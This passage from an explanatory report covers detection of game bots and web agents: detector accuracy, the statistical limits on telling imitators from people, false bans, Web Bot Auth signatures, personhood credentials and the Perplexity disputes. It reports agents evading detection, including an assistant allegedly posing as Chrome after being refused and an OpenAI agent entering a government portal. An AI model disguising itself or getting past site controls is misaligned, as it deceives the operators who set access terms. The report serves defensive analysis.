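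XGuardian's accuracy was 88.9% in Counter-Strike 2, 84.1% in its predecessor and 81.6% in Farlight84, a mobile game. The method can therefore work in different games, but each game had its own training data. Like self-similarity, XGuardian apparently has to be retrained for each game. The study does not test whether a detector trained on one game can catch cheaters in another.

The reported "recall", normally the share of cheaters caught, is averaged over cheaters and honest players, weighted by their numbers, so it always equals the accuracy. The reported "false positive rate" always equals one minus the average precision, so it is not the share of honest players wrongly flagged. For the main Counter-Strike 2 test, with 127 cheaters and 1,754 honest players, the published averages fit a detector that caught 96 cheaters and wrongly flagged 178 honest players. That is a detection rate of about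 76%, a false positive rate of about 10% and a precision of about 35%. Flagging nobody would have given a higher accuracy, 93.2%.

The same arithmetic shows that the detector was unstable. Zhang and colleagues split their data into three parts and tried all six ways of assigning them to training, adjustment and testing. The implied detection rate ranged from about 30% to about 94%. Accuracy stayed between 87% and 91%, which they interpret as stable performance, but it varied little because more than nine in ten players were honest.

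There is even less evidence on new cheats. The labels record whether a player cheated but not how, and the researchers split the matches at random, so the same cheat could appear in both the training and the test data. To test imitation, they selected 22 cheaters whose play came within 10% of the honest average on at least one measurement. XGuardian caught 18 (82%), slightly more than its implied rate for all cheaters in the same test, so these players were apparently no harder to catch than the rest. But none of them came that close to the honest average on two measurements, so the result doesn't show how well XGuardian detects good imitation.

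XGuardian also did badly in the AimTrap study, which used a cheat that wasn't in XGuardian's own data. It failed to process some matches, and another possible reason is that it uses the time within the match. Its accuracy in Counter-Strike 2 fell from 88.9% to 80.1% when this information was removed. Zhang and colleagues explain that some cheaters switch on their cheat only after falling behind, which is plausible, but such habits may differ between platforms.

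A cheat that imitates legitimate play can still help a weak player, who gains a lot from aiming like a good one. The learned aimbot in Doom improved its users' accuracy while staying hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues argue that a cheat which perfectly imitated legitimate play would be useless because it would give no advantage, but that holds only if the cheater has to imitate someone no better than themselves.

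### A limit on every detector

In a controlled stress test of browsing agents in November 2026, Nilforushan and colleagues found that combined imitation passed every passive check, but the timing between actions remained a possible signal. How much a remaining difference can help a detector is partly a mathematical question.

Suppose a detector looks at one action and decides whether to flag it. In effect, it chooses a set of behaviours, A, to flag. Its detection rate is the probability that a bot's action falls in A, and its false positive rate is the same probability for a person. The gap between the two rates can't be larger than the biggest gap for any possible choice of A, which mathematicians call the total variation distance, or TV:

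detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV = ½ Σ |b(x) − h(x)|

Here b(x) is the probability that a bot behaves in way x, and h(x) is the probability that a person does. TV is 0 if bots and people behave identically and 1 if their behaviour never overlaps.

Suppose people make short pauses 20% of the time, medium ones 50% and long ones 30%, while a bot makes them 30%, 50% and 20% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.1. A detector that flags every short pause flags 30% of the bot's actions and 20% of human ones. The difference is 0.1, the largest gap that a TV of 0.1 allows.

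At a low false positive rate, the detector may not reach this limit. To flag only 1% of human actions, it could flag one short pause in twenty, chosen at random. It would then catch 1.5% of the bot's actions, while the formula's limit is 11%.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a similar limit on the best possible detector's AUC: AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2. A TV of 0.1 allows an AUC of at most 0.595, and an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. The paper is about AI-written text, but the formula applies to any behaviour. In its experiments, the estimated TV between human and AI text shrank as language models advanced.

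How well a detector can tell bots from humans is limited by the data it records. No analysis of the same data can raise that limit, but recording something new can. An aimbot that perfectly matched human mouse movement would defeat every detector that records only the mouse, but it might still be caught aiming at a decoy. This limit supports Witschel and Wressnegger's judgement that refining features is unlikely to be enough.

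### How many actions a detector needs

A difference between bots and people that is too small to identify a bot from one action can be enough over many actions. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about text, using the example of an account with many posts. If the samples are independent, the total variation distance between bot and human records approaches 1 as the records get longer, unless bots and people behave identically. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving a small difference makes the required record about four times as long.

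A method devised by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s gives more exact numbers. Wald's sequential test examines actions one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough:

1. For each action x, calculate ln(b(x)/h(x)). This is positive if the action is more typical of a bot and negative if it is more typical of a person.
2. Add the result to a running total.
3. Flag the player if the total rises to ln((1 − β)/α), and clear the player if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Otherwise, wait for the next action.

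Here α is the false positive rate and 1 − β is the detection rate. With α = 0.0001 and 1 − β = 0.9, the test flags a player at about 9.1 and clears one at about −2.3.

The average amount that a bot's action adds to the total is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. Its unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. A bot reaches the upper limit 90% of the time and the lower one 10% of the time, so the average number of actions before a decision is roughly

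(0.9 × 9.1 − 0.1 × 2.3) / D ≈ 8 / D.

To picture D, suppose people pause before half of their clicks and the bot pauses slightly more often. The times below assume one action every 1.1 seconds, the average that Gianvecchio and colleagues measured in World of Warcraft.

| Difference per action | The bot pauses before | Average actions needed | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 66% of clicks | 160 | 3 minutes |
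| 0.01 nats | 57% of clicks | 800 | 15 minutes |
| 0.0001 nats | 50.7% of clicks | 80,000 | 24 hours |

If the actions are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average. A game company can easily record 80,000 actions from a bot that plays all week. But a website that sees an agent for three minutes could catch an imitator only if it still differs quite a lot from people.

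### Why real records fall short

The calculation underestimates how many actions the test needs for real players, partly because their actions are not independent. Someone hunting monsters may click in nearly the same way for minutes at a time. If actions come in runs of 20 nearly identical ones, 800 actions contain only about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the test needs about 16,000 actions instead of 800. A test that ignores this will also make more mistakes than its stated error rate implies, because it counts one unusual run as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

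People also differ from each other, and a longer record does not solve this problem. In the example, people pause before half of their clicks on average, but some will naturally pause before 57% of them, as the bot does. The test cannot distinguish these people from the bot, so it will flag 90% of them, and more data would only confirm that they pause often. Even if only 2% of people have this habit, the false positive rate is at least 1.8%, or 180 times the intended rate.

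Comparing players with their own past could help. Kanervisto and colleagues suggest looking for sudden changes in a player's behaviour and then examining that player more closely. But this requires a trustworthy earlier record. An account that has used a bot since its first day doesn't have one, and neither does an agent that starts every visit in a new browser.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows b(x) for an imitator that has not appeared yet. A detector has to use the behaviour of older bots instead, and extra data can then make its answer worse. Suppose the test expects a bot that pauses before 57% of clicks, but a new one pauses before 52%. Each pause adds 0.131 to the total and each click without a pause subtracts 0.151. The average change is

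0.52 × 0.131 − 0.48 × 0.151 ≈ −0.004.

The new bot behaves differently from people, but its score falls by about 0.4 with every hundred actions, so the longer it plays, the more strongly the test indicates that it is human.

A detector could avoid assumptions about bots by flagging anything unusual for a person. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, two detectors of this kind had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90 on unseen attacks, but caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of those attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. A good imitator would probably be harder to catch, because it behaves in ways that are common among people, while these attacks were not designed to resemble normal traffic.

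## Choosing a threshold and responding to a flag

A company using a detector has to decide how high a score must be before it acts, and how to respond. These decisions depend on each other, because a threshold that is too loose for a permanent ban may be strict enough for a two-second delay.

### Flags in a million sessions

Suppose a site receives a million sessions, 1% of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents. The number of people it flags depends on the false positive rate:

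| False positive rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 99 | 99% |

A stricter threshold normally also misses more agents, which the table does not include. It is often still worth using. If detection fell from 95% to 60%, precision at a false positive rate of 0.1% would be 86%.

The programs or cheaters a company wants to find may make up less than 1% of accounts. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports that the site closed the accounts of 0.52% of its active users for cheating in January. At that rate, the detector in the first row would have a precision of only 33%. The true share of cheaters is presumably higher, since 0.52% includes only those the site caught.

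A second check can help a great deal. Before any flag, the odds that a session comes from an agent are 1 to 99. The first-row detector is 95 times as likely to flag an agent as a person, so a flag multiplies the odds by 95, to about even. A second flag from an independent, equally accurate check would raise the probability to 99%. But two checks that both react to unusual browsers are not independent, so the second would add much less.

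### What a test on thirty people can show

A false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to demonstrate. The detector that Gianvecchio and colleagues built for World of Warcraft flagged none of their 30 human players. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of human players, the chance that it flags none of 30 is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. The result therefore can't rule out a true rate of nearly one in ten. At a rate of 9.5%, the detector in the example above would flag about 94,000 people along with 9,500 agents, for a precision of 9%.

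If a detector makes no errors on n people, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Supporting a claimed error rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 people without an error. Those people also need to be varied. Only one of the 30 players that Gianvecchio and colleagues recruited was over 45.

A website can easily get a larger sample by running a new detector for a few weeks without acting on its flags. Customers who have bought and received goods for years are probably human, so the share of their sessions that the detector flags is a rough estimate of its false positive rate. The estimate may be too low for new visitors, and some long-time customers now send agents, so some of the flags on their sessions may be correct.

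### People who resemble programs

Very keen players are the best-documented case in games of people who could be mistaken for bots. In *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, Mark Gerhard of Jagex, which publishes the role-playing game RuneScape, wrote that two of the game's three highest-ranked players averaged about 13 hours a day. The average player spent about two hours in the game on a weekday. A rule that flagged everyone who averaged more than 12 hours a day would catch many bots, but also these two players.

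Park, Park and Kim (2020), in *Understand Watchdogs*, trained a neural network on data from Aion and examined the people it had wrongly flagged as bots. Many had gained experience points or collected items at an unusual rate. The researchers used those features to create a third class, "heavy user", and retrained the network. The number of people wrongly flagged fell from 881 to 327, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 96.0%. The gain may be smaller on new players because the researchers defined the class from the network's mistakes.

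Unusual equipment and settings also cause false positives. Valve's anti-cheat system, VAC, banned Counter-Strike 2 players who had switched on Anti-Lag+, a feature of AMD's graphics driver. HotHardware's *Valve Counter Strike 2 Ban Wave Obliterates Seemingly Innocent Accounts* explains that the feature set off VAC by redirecting some of the game's function calls. AFK Gaming's *Counter-Strike 2 VAC Ban Wave Causes Chaos in the Community* reports that VAC banned other players for using a very high mouse sensitivity.

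In December 2025 VAC banned the competitive player Ben "HAMBOOGA" Wetrich, probably because of a key he had set to turn his character left. Dust2.us' *HAMBOOGA unbanned after Valve addresses false bans in update* reports that a player could reproduce the ban, which seemed to happen when the game lagged. Valve reversed his ban and others like it within days, and reversed another set in January, according to the patch notes in AllPatchNotes' *January 22 update* (2026). Both times, Valve said the number of affected users was small.

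People who share a computer also risk being banned for someone else's bot. When the publisher of the space game EVE Online finds a bot on one account, it bans every account associated with that player. EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) lists 3,165 accounts banned for automation and notes that not all of them were running bots. The policy is reasonable if one person owns all the accounts, but two siblings on one computer can look like one owner, and the innocent one could then be banned too.

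Websites can make similar mistakes with people who use screen readers, voice control, password managers or privacy software, because their sessions may lack the usual mouse movement, typing or cookies. An office or mobile network can also put thousands of people behind one IP address.

There are few public figures on how often sites wrongly flag these groups, so each site has to measure its own error rate. One person may also belong to several groups. A blind customer using a privacy browser could trigger three checks at once, so a rule that requires three signals would not protect that customer.

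### Why game companies delay bans

If a ban arrives minutes after a bot changes its behaviour, the bot's maker can easily guess the reason, so game companies often wait. Mod MMG says that Jagex bans bots at random intervals a few days after first detecting them. Blizzard also bans in waves, which catch many cheaters at once without revealing how they were detected, according to Mein-MMO's *WoW*. Because thousands of accounts with different habits are banned together, bot makers learn little from any one of them.

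Delaying bans gives bots more time to earn money. Suppose a new account costs $15 to set up and earns $5 a week. A ban after two weeks leaves its owner with a $5 loss, while a ban after eight weeks leaves a $25 profit. A company that waits a long time between ban waves may keep its detector secret but let bot owners earn enough to replace their banned accounts.

Delayed bans also complicate appeals. Many former bot users were playing by hand when Jagex banned them, so they thought the company had made a mistake. An honest player who was wrongly banned would make much the same complaint.

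Ban waves can come often enough to hurt bot operators. SIH's *Valve Just Wiped Out Another Round of CS2 Farms* describes five rounds of bans in Counter-Strike 2 between February and August 2026, against accounts that collect valuable items by pretending to play. One operator reportedly went from more than 250 accounts to about ten. SIH writes for people who trade these items, and most of its counts come from incomplete public trackers, which can differ widely. For 25 July, one tracker recorded 3,854 bans and another recorded 21,042.

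The summer ban waves hit farms in a two-against-two mode, where an operator can fill a whole match with bots. SIH thinks Valve avoided a larger mode because bots there mix with live players and are harder to distinguish from players who have left the keyboard. If so, Valve chose its targets partly based on the risk of wrongful bans.

### Ban totals and returning bots

Publishers report very large numbers of bans. Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) reports 4.29 million in Old School RuneScape in 2025, and Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) reports more than 6.2 million in the first five months of 2026. Blizzard took 203,026 actions against cheating and exploitation in World of Warcraft in October 2023, according to Warcraft Tavern's *Recent Actions Against Exploitative Accounts* (2023). Valve banned 960,000 farming accounts in one day in March 2026, according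 to Counter-Strike 2's lead developer, quoted in PCGamesN's *Valve VAC bans a million CS2 accounts in one day*.

These totals count accounts, which are easy to create. Programs often create hundreds or thousands of EVE Online accounts at a time, and the game's developer suspends most of them before anyone logs in. A rise in bans may therefore mean only that the same operators are registering again more quickly.

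Bots return after bans. Before a purge in 2011, about 200,000 suspicious accounts entered RuneScape every day. Mod MMG says that 95% of them disappeared overnight and that bots were back at their old volume within a year. Blizzard's *Actions Taken to Address Exploitative Gameplay*, a 2020 statement about more than 74,000 closed or suspended accounts, describes cheaters who came back on a new account with the same character name, and calls bans a cost of doing business for the operators. In Wowhead's *Combating Botting and Exploitative Accounts in Season of Discovery Phase 2*, Blizzard's developers explain that players may see more bots after a ban wave because the new characters start together and travel the same route.

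Price changes are better evidence of whether a ban campaign reduced botting than the number of accounts banned. After Jagex's campaign in 2026, items that bots used to supply rose in price by 40% to 90%, as they would if supply had fallen, and players found once-crowded hunting grounds empty. The improvement may not last, because Notebookcheck reports that some bot farmers are holding large reserves of accounts until enforcement eases.

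### Taking away the profit

A company can also try to reduce demand for farmed gold. Since 2013 Jagex has sold bonds, which players buy with real money and can exchange for gold in the game, so they can get gold without dealing with a farmer. Gerhard credits bonds and better detection for record low levels of suspicious activity, but Jagex introduced both in the same period, so their separate effects are unclear.

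Legal gold sales change the game for players who take no part in them. The World of Warcraft Classic team resisted a similar token for years because scarce gold was central to how people played, according to Blizzard's *Thoughts on WoW Token in Wrath Classic*.

Penalising buyers reduces demand more directly. EVE Online deducts illegally bought currency from the player's balance, which can leave it negative. It usually bans players temporarily for a first offence of automation but permanently for selling currency. Jagex toughened its treatment of buyers in September 2025.

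Limits on trade can also work, but they restrict honest players too. Engadget's *RuneScape is losing the war on bots* reports that gold farming and bots increased sharply when RuneScape brought back free trade. Blizzard limited World of Warcraft Classic players to 30 dungeon visits a day. Several people who replied to its 2020 statement complained that the cap hurt dedicated players and did little against bots. A limit doesn't require a detector, but the people most likely to reach it are the heavy players whom detectors already mistake for bots.

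### Human review and appeals

Human review is slow when the evidence is unclear. Blizzard says if its automatic systems find nothing abnormal, staff have to prove that nobody is at the keyboard, which can take a long time. Jagex's *Player Support is Changing* (2025) says a second staff member checks every ban. At about 12,000 Old School RuneScape bans a day, one-minute checks would occupy 25 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Either the checks are very brief or staff approve similar accounts in groups.

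Jagex also allows a second appeal. It processed 89,000 appeals in the first few months of its new system and says that its false positive ban rate is below 1%, but doesn't say what that is a percentage of. One per cent of the year's Old School RuneScape bans would be 42,900 accounts, while one per cent of the appeals would be 890. Many people never appeal, so a careful check of randomly chosen bans would give a more reliable figure than one based on appeals. The most common reason for lifting a ban was that someone had hijacked the account. In those cases, the detector may have correctly identified a bot, but the ban punished the account's owner instead of the hijacker.

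Valve allows no appeals against VAC bans. The reversals in December and January show that the system makes mistakes, which makes this policy hard to defend. Players whose problem affects nobody else have the least chance of getting Valve's attention.

Activision sometimes shadow bans a Call of Duty player while it investigates them. The player may get worse matches, or be unable to play, for a few days to a couple of weeks. Enough reports from other players can trigger a shadow ban, according to PC Gamer's *For COD's sake*. The penalty is reversible, but it is fairly harsh for someone who only annoyed an opponent.

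### Levelling curves and a second reviewer

Son and Kim's system groups characters by their levelling times. They designed it with disputes in mind, and its evidence is simple enough to show on a chart. The system uses only the first 50 levels, because levelling times after that are too irregular even among bots. A group needs at least three members. GPT-4o, the second reviewer, works from written criteria without worked examples. A game master can then check the remaining levelling curves before any penalty.

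Suppose three characters each took 4, 6, 9 and 15 minutes over the same four levels, and a fourth took 4, 11, 7 and 40. A reviewer can easily see that the fourth character doesn't match the others.

Son and Kim trained the network on three months of logs from three mobile games, each with about 200,000 daily players, and tested the system on two weeks of data from January 2025. The table shows the results before and after GPT-4o's review. A lower access score means closer links through shared addresses and devices, as it does for characters that move together.

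| Game | Characters flagged per day | Access score | Average difference in minutes per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 92.1 → 49.7 | 2.66 → 1.80 | 12.4 → 12.6 |
| G2 | 71.7 → 47.1 | 2.24 → 1.80 | 22.6 → 19.5 |
| G3 | 129.9 → 84.1 | 1.81 → 1.41 | 8.6 → 5.3 |

GPT-4o removed between 34% and 46% of the flagged characters. In G1, the remaining characters' levelling times were no more alike on average than before, even though GPT-4o was supposed to remove the characters that didn't match. The test had no labels, so we can't tell how many of the removed characters were honest players and how many were bots it wrongly cleared.

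The language model worked only as a second stage. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the raw levelling logs without any groups, its results were unreliable, partly because the logs were too long.

### When an explanation is worth some accuracy

Players can challenge bans in court, and a company that won't disclose its evidence may lose. Activision banned a player known as b00lin after 36 hours in a test version of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II. It refused to say what software it had found because the details might expose its detection methods. According to b00lin, the company's lawyers had no evidence to present in court. The judge ordered Activision to lift the ban and pay £711 in costs, 763 days after the dispute began. PC Gamer's report relies mainly on b00lin's account, and Activision did not answer its questions.

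An explainable detector can also leave fewer innocent people banned, even if it makes more mistakes at first. In an invented example, an opaque detector wrongly bans 100 people and an explainable one wrongly bans 150. If reviewers can correct 20% of the opaque detector's errors and 80% of the explainable one's, the opaque detector leaves 80 people wrongly banned and the explainable one leaves 30. A company could therefore reasonably accept a slightly less accurate detector if people can check its reasons.

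The explanation given to a player has to be true, and a list of a model's most important features can mislead. Hours played per day ranked first in one of the models that Park and colleagues trained, but accuracy stayed at about 88.5% when they removed it along with the number of items collected per day, presumably because other features carried the same information. "You were banned for playing too long" would have been a poor explanation of that model's decision. A chart of four characters that gained 50 levels in nearly identical times is better, because the player can dispute the times.

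A company can show this kind of evidence without publishing its threshold or everything else it measures. It still needs some secrecy, because any bot maker who appeals can get the same detailed explanation as an honest player.

### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

A website can choose among milder responses than a ban:

| Response | Effect on a person flagged by mistake | Suitable use |
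|---|---|---|
| Log the session | None that the person notices | Testing a new detector |
| Slow it down | Pages load a second or two later | Bulk copying |
| Ask for proof | An extra step, which some disabled people can't complete | Opening an account or posting |
| Charge | The person pays or leaves | Crawlers run by identifiable companies |
| Limit an action | The person can buy two tickets instead of ten | Scarce stock |
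| Block | The person leaves | Attacks, with strong evidence |

Let p be the probability that a flagged session is an unwanted program. Let B be what the response saves if it is, and C what the response costs if the session belongs to a customer. Responding is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose blocking a scraper saves a shop 10 cents. If 3% of visitors would have earned the shop $50 each, wrongly blocking a visitor costs $1.50 on average. The shop should block only if p is above 94%, so even the detector with 91% precision in the earlier table is not precise enough. A two-second delay might save only 2 cents when it affects a scraper, but cost a tenth of a cent when it affects a customer. The delay is worthwhile whenever p is above about 5%, so the detector with 49% precision is easily good enough.

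Precision is an average over all flagged sessions, and sessions just above the threshold are less certain than the rest. A shop choosing a threshold has to count a customer's assistant as a customer, since blocking it loses the same sale. An agent that can show who operates it may deserve a milder response than an anonymous one with the same score.

A delay on each page holds up a scraper far longer than a shopper. At two seconds a page, a person who opens thirty pages loses a minute, while a program that copies a million pages one at a time loses 23 days. An operator who spreads the work over 100 connections loses less than six hours, so the delay works best against small operations. A person who suddenly has to pay for a free page will probably leave, so charging is a harsher response than it sounds.

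Ban waves work only if the account still exists when the ban comes. A game company can wait three weeks and still take the character and any gold not yet transferred. A program that copies a website's price list in three minutes will be finished long before then, and may never return under the same address. The site has to respond during the visit, even though an immediate block lets the operator infer that something in that session revealed the program. Slowing the site's responses is a less obvious sign of detection, because pages load slowly for many reasons.

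Some websites can wait before deciding how to respond to a flag. A ticket seller can accept a suspicious order, compare it with others over the next few days and cancel a whole group of orders before the event. A marketplace can similarly hold a new seller's payments while it decides. Both still control something valuable after the visit ends, unlike a site that only publishes pages.

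## Asking agents to identify themselves

Detection would matter less if honest agents identified themselves, or if people could prove they were human. There is some precedent for the first approach in games, a few of which allow bots under set rules.

### Permitted bots in games

Lichess, a free chess site, has had labelled bot accounts since 2018. An operator creates an account and, before it has played any games, permanently converts it into a bot account, which shows the title BOT beside its name. Bots can play rated games, but only through direct challenges, so automatic pairing never matches a person with a bot. Using a chess program during a game on any other account is cheating.

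The label is useful to programmers who want to test a chess program and to people who want a strong opponent, but not to someone who wants to seem better at chess than they are. Labelled accounts have therefore probably done little to reduce hidden cheating, although no one seems to have published counts of it from before and after 2018. Chess.com also has labelled computer opponents and still has to close accounts for cheating.

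Automation built into a game has not eliminated hidden bots either. NCSoft's Game B has its own hunting mode, yet L-BotTRep still found many groups of bots there. A built-in mode is enough for players who want to progress while asleep, but gold farmers want to run dozens of characters and sell what those characters collect. The official bot in Yul-Hyul-Gang-Ho Online was popular, so it may well have replaced some unauthorised bots, but nobody appears to have measured how many.

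### How Web Bot Auth works

Websites have long relied on the user-agent string, a request header that names the visiting program. Any program can copy another's string. Web Bot Auth replaces this with a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, while anyone can use the public key to check a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure:

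1. The agent's operator creates the two keys and publishes the public one in a file on its own website, normally at a standard address.
2. Before each request, the agent's software signs several details. These include the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the key file, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
3. The agent sends the signature and these details in the request's headers.
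4. The site fetches the key file, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own rule for that operator's address, such as admitting, slowing or blocking the agent.

A signature made for a railway's site won't work on a bank's site, because it includes the railway's name. But the minimum version of the signature covers nothing else about the request, so anyone who intercepts the signature could use it for any page or action on the railway's site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and suggest also signing the page address and type of request. According to *web-bot-auth*, a blog's guide to the protocol, Cloudflare recommends a lifetime of about one minute.

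Stolen keys are harder to deal with. An operator can remove a stolen key from its file, but sites will keep accepting the key until their saved copies of the file expire. In the draft's example, a copy lasts a day.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the request. If the address belongs to a well-known AI company, that is good evidence that the request came through the company's systems. If someone registered the address yesterday, the signature only lets the site recognise the same operator next time. An operator with a bad reputation can also move to a new address. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this; they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

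The signature does not identify the user. The draft leaves out user authentication and delegation, and it advises against keys tied to one person because sites could use them to track that person. Two services, such as an agent and the remote browser it runs in, can sign the same request. Their signatures show that the request passed through both, but not that the agent's owner authorised the browser to act.

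A valid signature also doesn't show intent. Zhen and Hamilton contrast their scalper, who sends 10,000 agents to buy up a product, with 10,000 customers who each send one. If everyone used the same company's agent, all 20,000 sessions would have valid signatures from the same address. A hijacked agent would also sign its requests correctly. A companion IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets operators publish a description of an agent's purpose and expected request rate. A site can check the stated rate against its own logs, but it can't verify the purpose.

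Signatures would help most with tracing harm to an agent's operator. If the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal had signed its requests, the agency could have read the operator's name in its logs instead of waiting for an email in September. Tracing an agent this way works only if every tool it can use to reach the internet signs the requests it sends.

Meunier and Major state that a site learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. Almost all human visitors send unsigned requests, and so do agents that have not adopted the protocol.

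### Adoption by late 2026

Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts to web engineers in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has since formed a working group. The group's current draft, dated 1 September 2026, is not yet a standard. According to *web-bot-auth*, the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, so it is at least four months late.

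Companies are already using signatures before the standard is finished. Cloudflare checks them for its customers, and Google said in October 2025 that it was adding support to its fraud-detection service. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. But few of the legitimate agent sessions that Arkose Labs counted had a verified identity, so signed agents are almost certainly still rare.

Signing is also easier for some agents than for others. An agent in its maker's data centre can use a key that never leaves it. If a company put the same key into a browser that millions of people download, someone would soon extract it. Each copy would need its own key or would have to request a signature from the company's servers. Both are feasible but take more work, and they may reveal to the company more about which sites its customers visit.

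### Personhood credentials

The opposite approach is to let people prove that they are people. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set out the idea of a personhood credential in 2024. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder can use it on many sites without revealing who they are. Neither the issuer nor the sites can connect one person's activity across sites, even if they share their records. A typical design works like this:

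1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer registers a scrambled version without seeing the number itself.
3. For each site, the phone calculates a pseudonym: hash(secret number, site name).
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that the pseudonym comes from a registered secret without revealing which one.

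A person always has the same pseudonym on one site, so a ticket seller can limit each buyer to two tickets. The person has a different pseudonym on each site, so sites can't match the pseudonyms to each other.

The main designs differ in how they carry out the first step:

| What the issuer checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An official document | A passport or national identity card | Excludes people without papers, and a government could issue extra ones |
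| The body | World, a company that scans people's irises | People have to visit a special scanner and trust its operator |
| Other people's word | Networks such as BrightID, whose members vouch for each other | Fake members can vouch for other fake members |

All three establish how many people hold credentials, but not who is using a credential at a given moment. Game operators have had trouble with the same problem.

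### Lending a verified account

In paid boosting, a customer hands an account to a skilled player, who raises its rank by winning games. Checking the owner's identity would not reveal the booster. In South Korea, where many games had tied accounts to national identity numbers, boosting was so persistent that the country made it a criminal offence in 2019. In 2021, China limited children to about three hours of online games a week and enforced the limit through real-name registration. Some children then rented accounts that adults had verified.

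People could lend personhood credentials in the same way. Suppose a scalper had to borrow 10,000 credentials at $5 each. That would cost $50,000, while having 10,000 CAPTCHAs solved would cost at most $50 at the prices Ousat and colleagues found. At $5 each, credentials would make large operations much more expensive, even if many people were willing to lend. They would do less to deter small ones. If each credential allowed two tickets, a scalper who wanted twenty extra tickets would need only ten willing friends.

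The privacy protection makes lending less risky for the lender. If a ticket seller bans a borrowed pseudonym, the lender loses access only to that seller, because no other site can recognise the same person. That loss doesn't matter to someone who never goes to concerts. Issuers could make lending harder by requiring a fingerprint or face scan at each use, but the lender could still approve requests for a fee, much as paid workers solve CAPTCHAs.

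A credential helps even less when its owner uses an agent. A survey participant can prove that they are a person and then let an agent answer every question. The credential would stop that participant from taking the survey fifty times, which helps the researcher, but it would not show that a person wrote the answers. A seller of scarce tickets may need only a limit per person, whether the customer or the customer's agent buys them.

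### Cloudflare and Perplexity

People disagree about whether an agent acting for a user has to identify itself, and the AI company Perplexity has been on the same side in both main cases.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare had created new websites that disallowed all bots, and when it asked Perplexity's search service about them, the service answered with details from their pages. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came from other network addresses, labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It argued that a site can't refuse or charge a visitor that changes its name after being refused.

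Perplexity replied that it fetched these pages because a user had asked a question, so its assistant should have the same access as the user's browser. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to Perplexity traffic from Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers.

The user's request is a reasonable argument for exempting an assistant from rules meant for bulk crawlers, but a weaker one for using a different name after a refusal. Outsiders can't easily tell who sent the disputed requests. With Web Bot Auth, a valid signature could have shown that a request came from Perplexity, but a missing signature could not have shown that it came from someone else.

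### Amazon and Perplexity

The second dispute concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon in a customer's account. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such products. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon sued in November 2025. It alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

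Amazon argues that a business buying from another business on a customer's behalf should operate openly and accept a refusal. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. Amazon also says that undeclared agents force it to build new detection systems. A site can't set terms for agents if it can't tell when one is present. A customer who gives an agent access to an account also creates a security risk that Amazon may have to deal with.

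Perplexity argues that the customer is the visitor and Comet is the customer's tool. It also says Amazon wants to block agents because they ignore advertising. That motive is plausible. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, has blocked dozens of outside agents and promotes its own shopping assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have shut out customers who had chosen to use it.

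An agent also has a technical reason to use Chrome's name, because some pages display properly only in browsers they recognise, as Meunier and Major mention. With a signature, the agent can keep the browser's name and identify itself separately, so compatibility is no longer a good reason to stay undeclared.

The courts have so far decided a narrower question. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant in its Comet browser out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect and cancelled it on 4 August. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's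 servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's.

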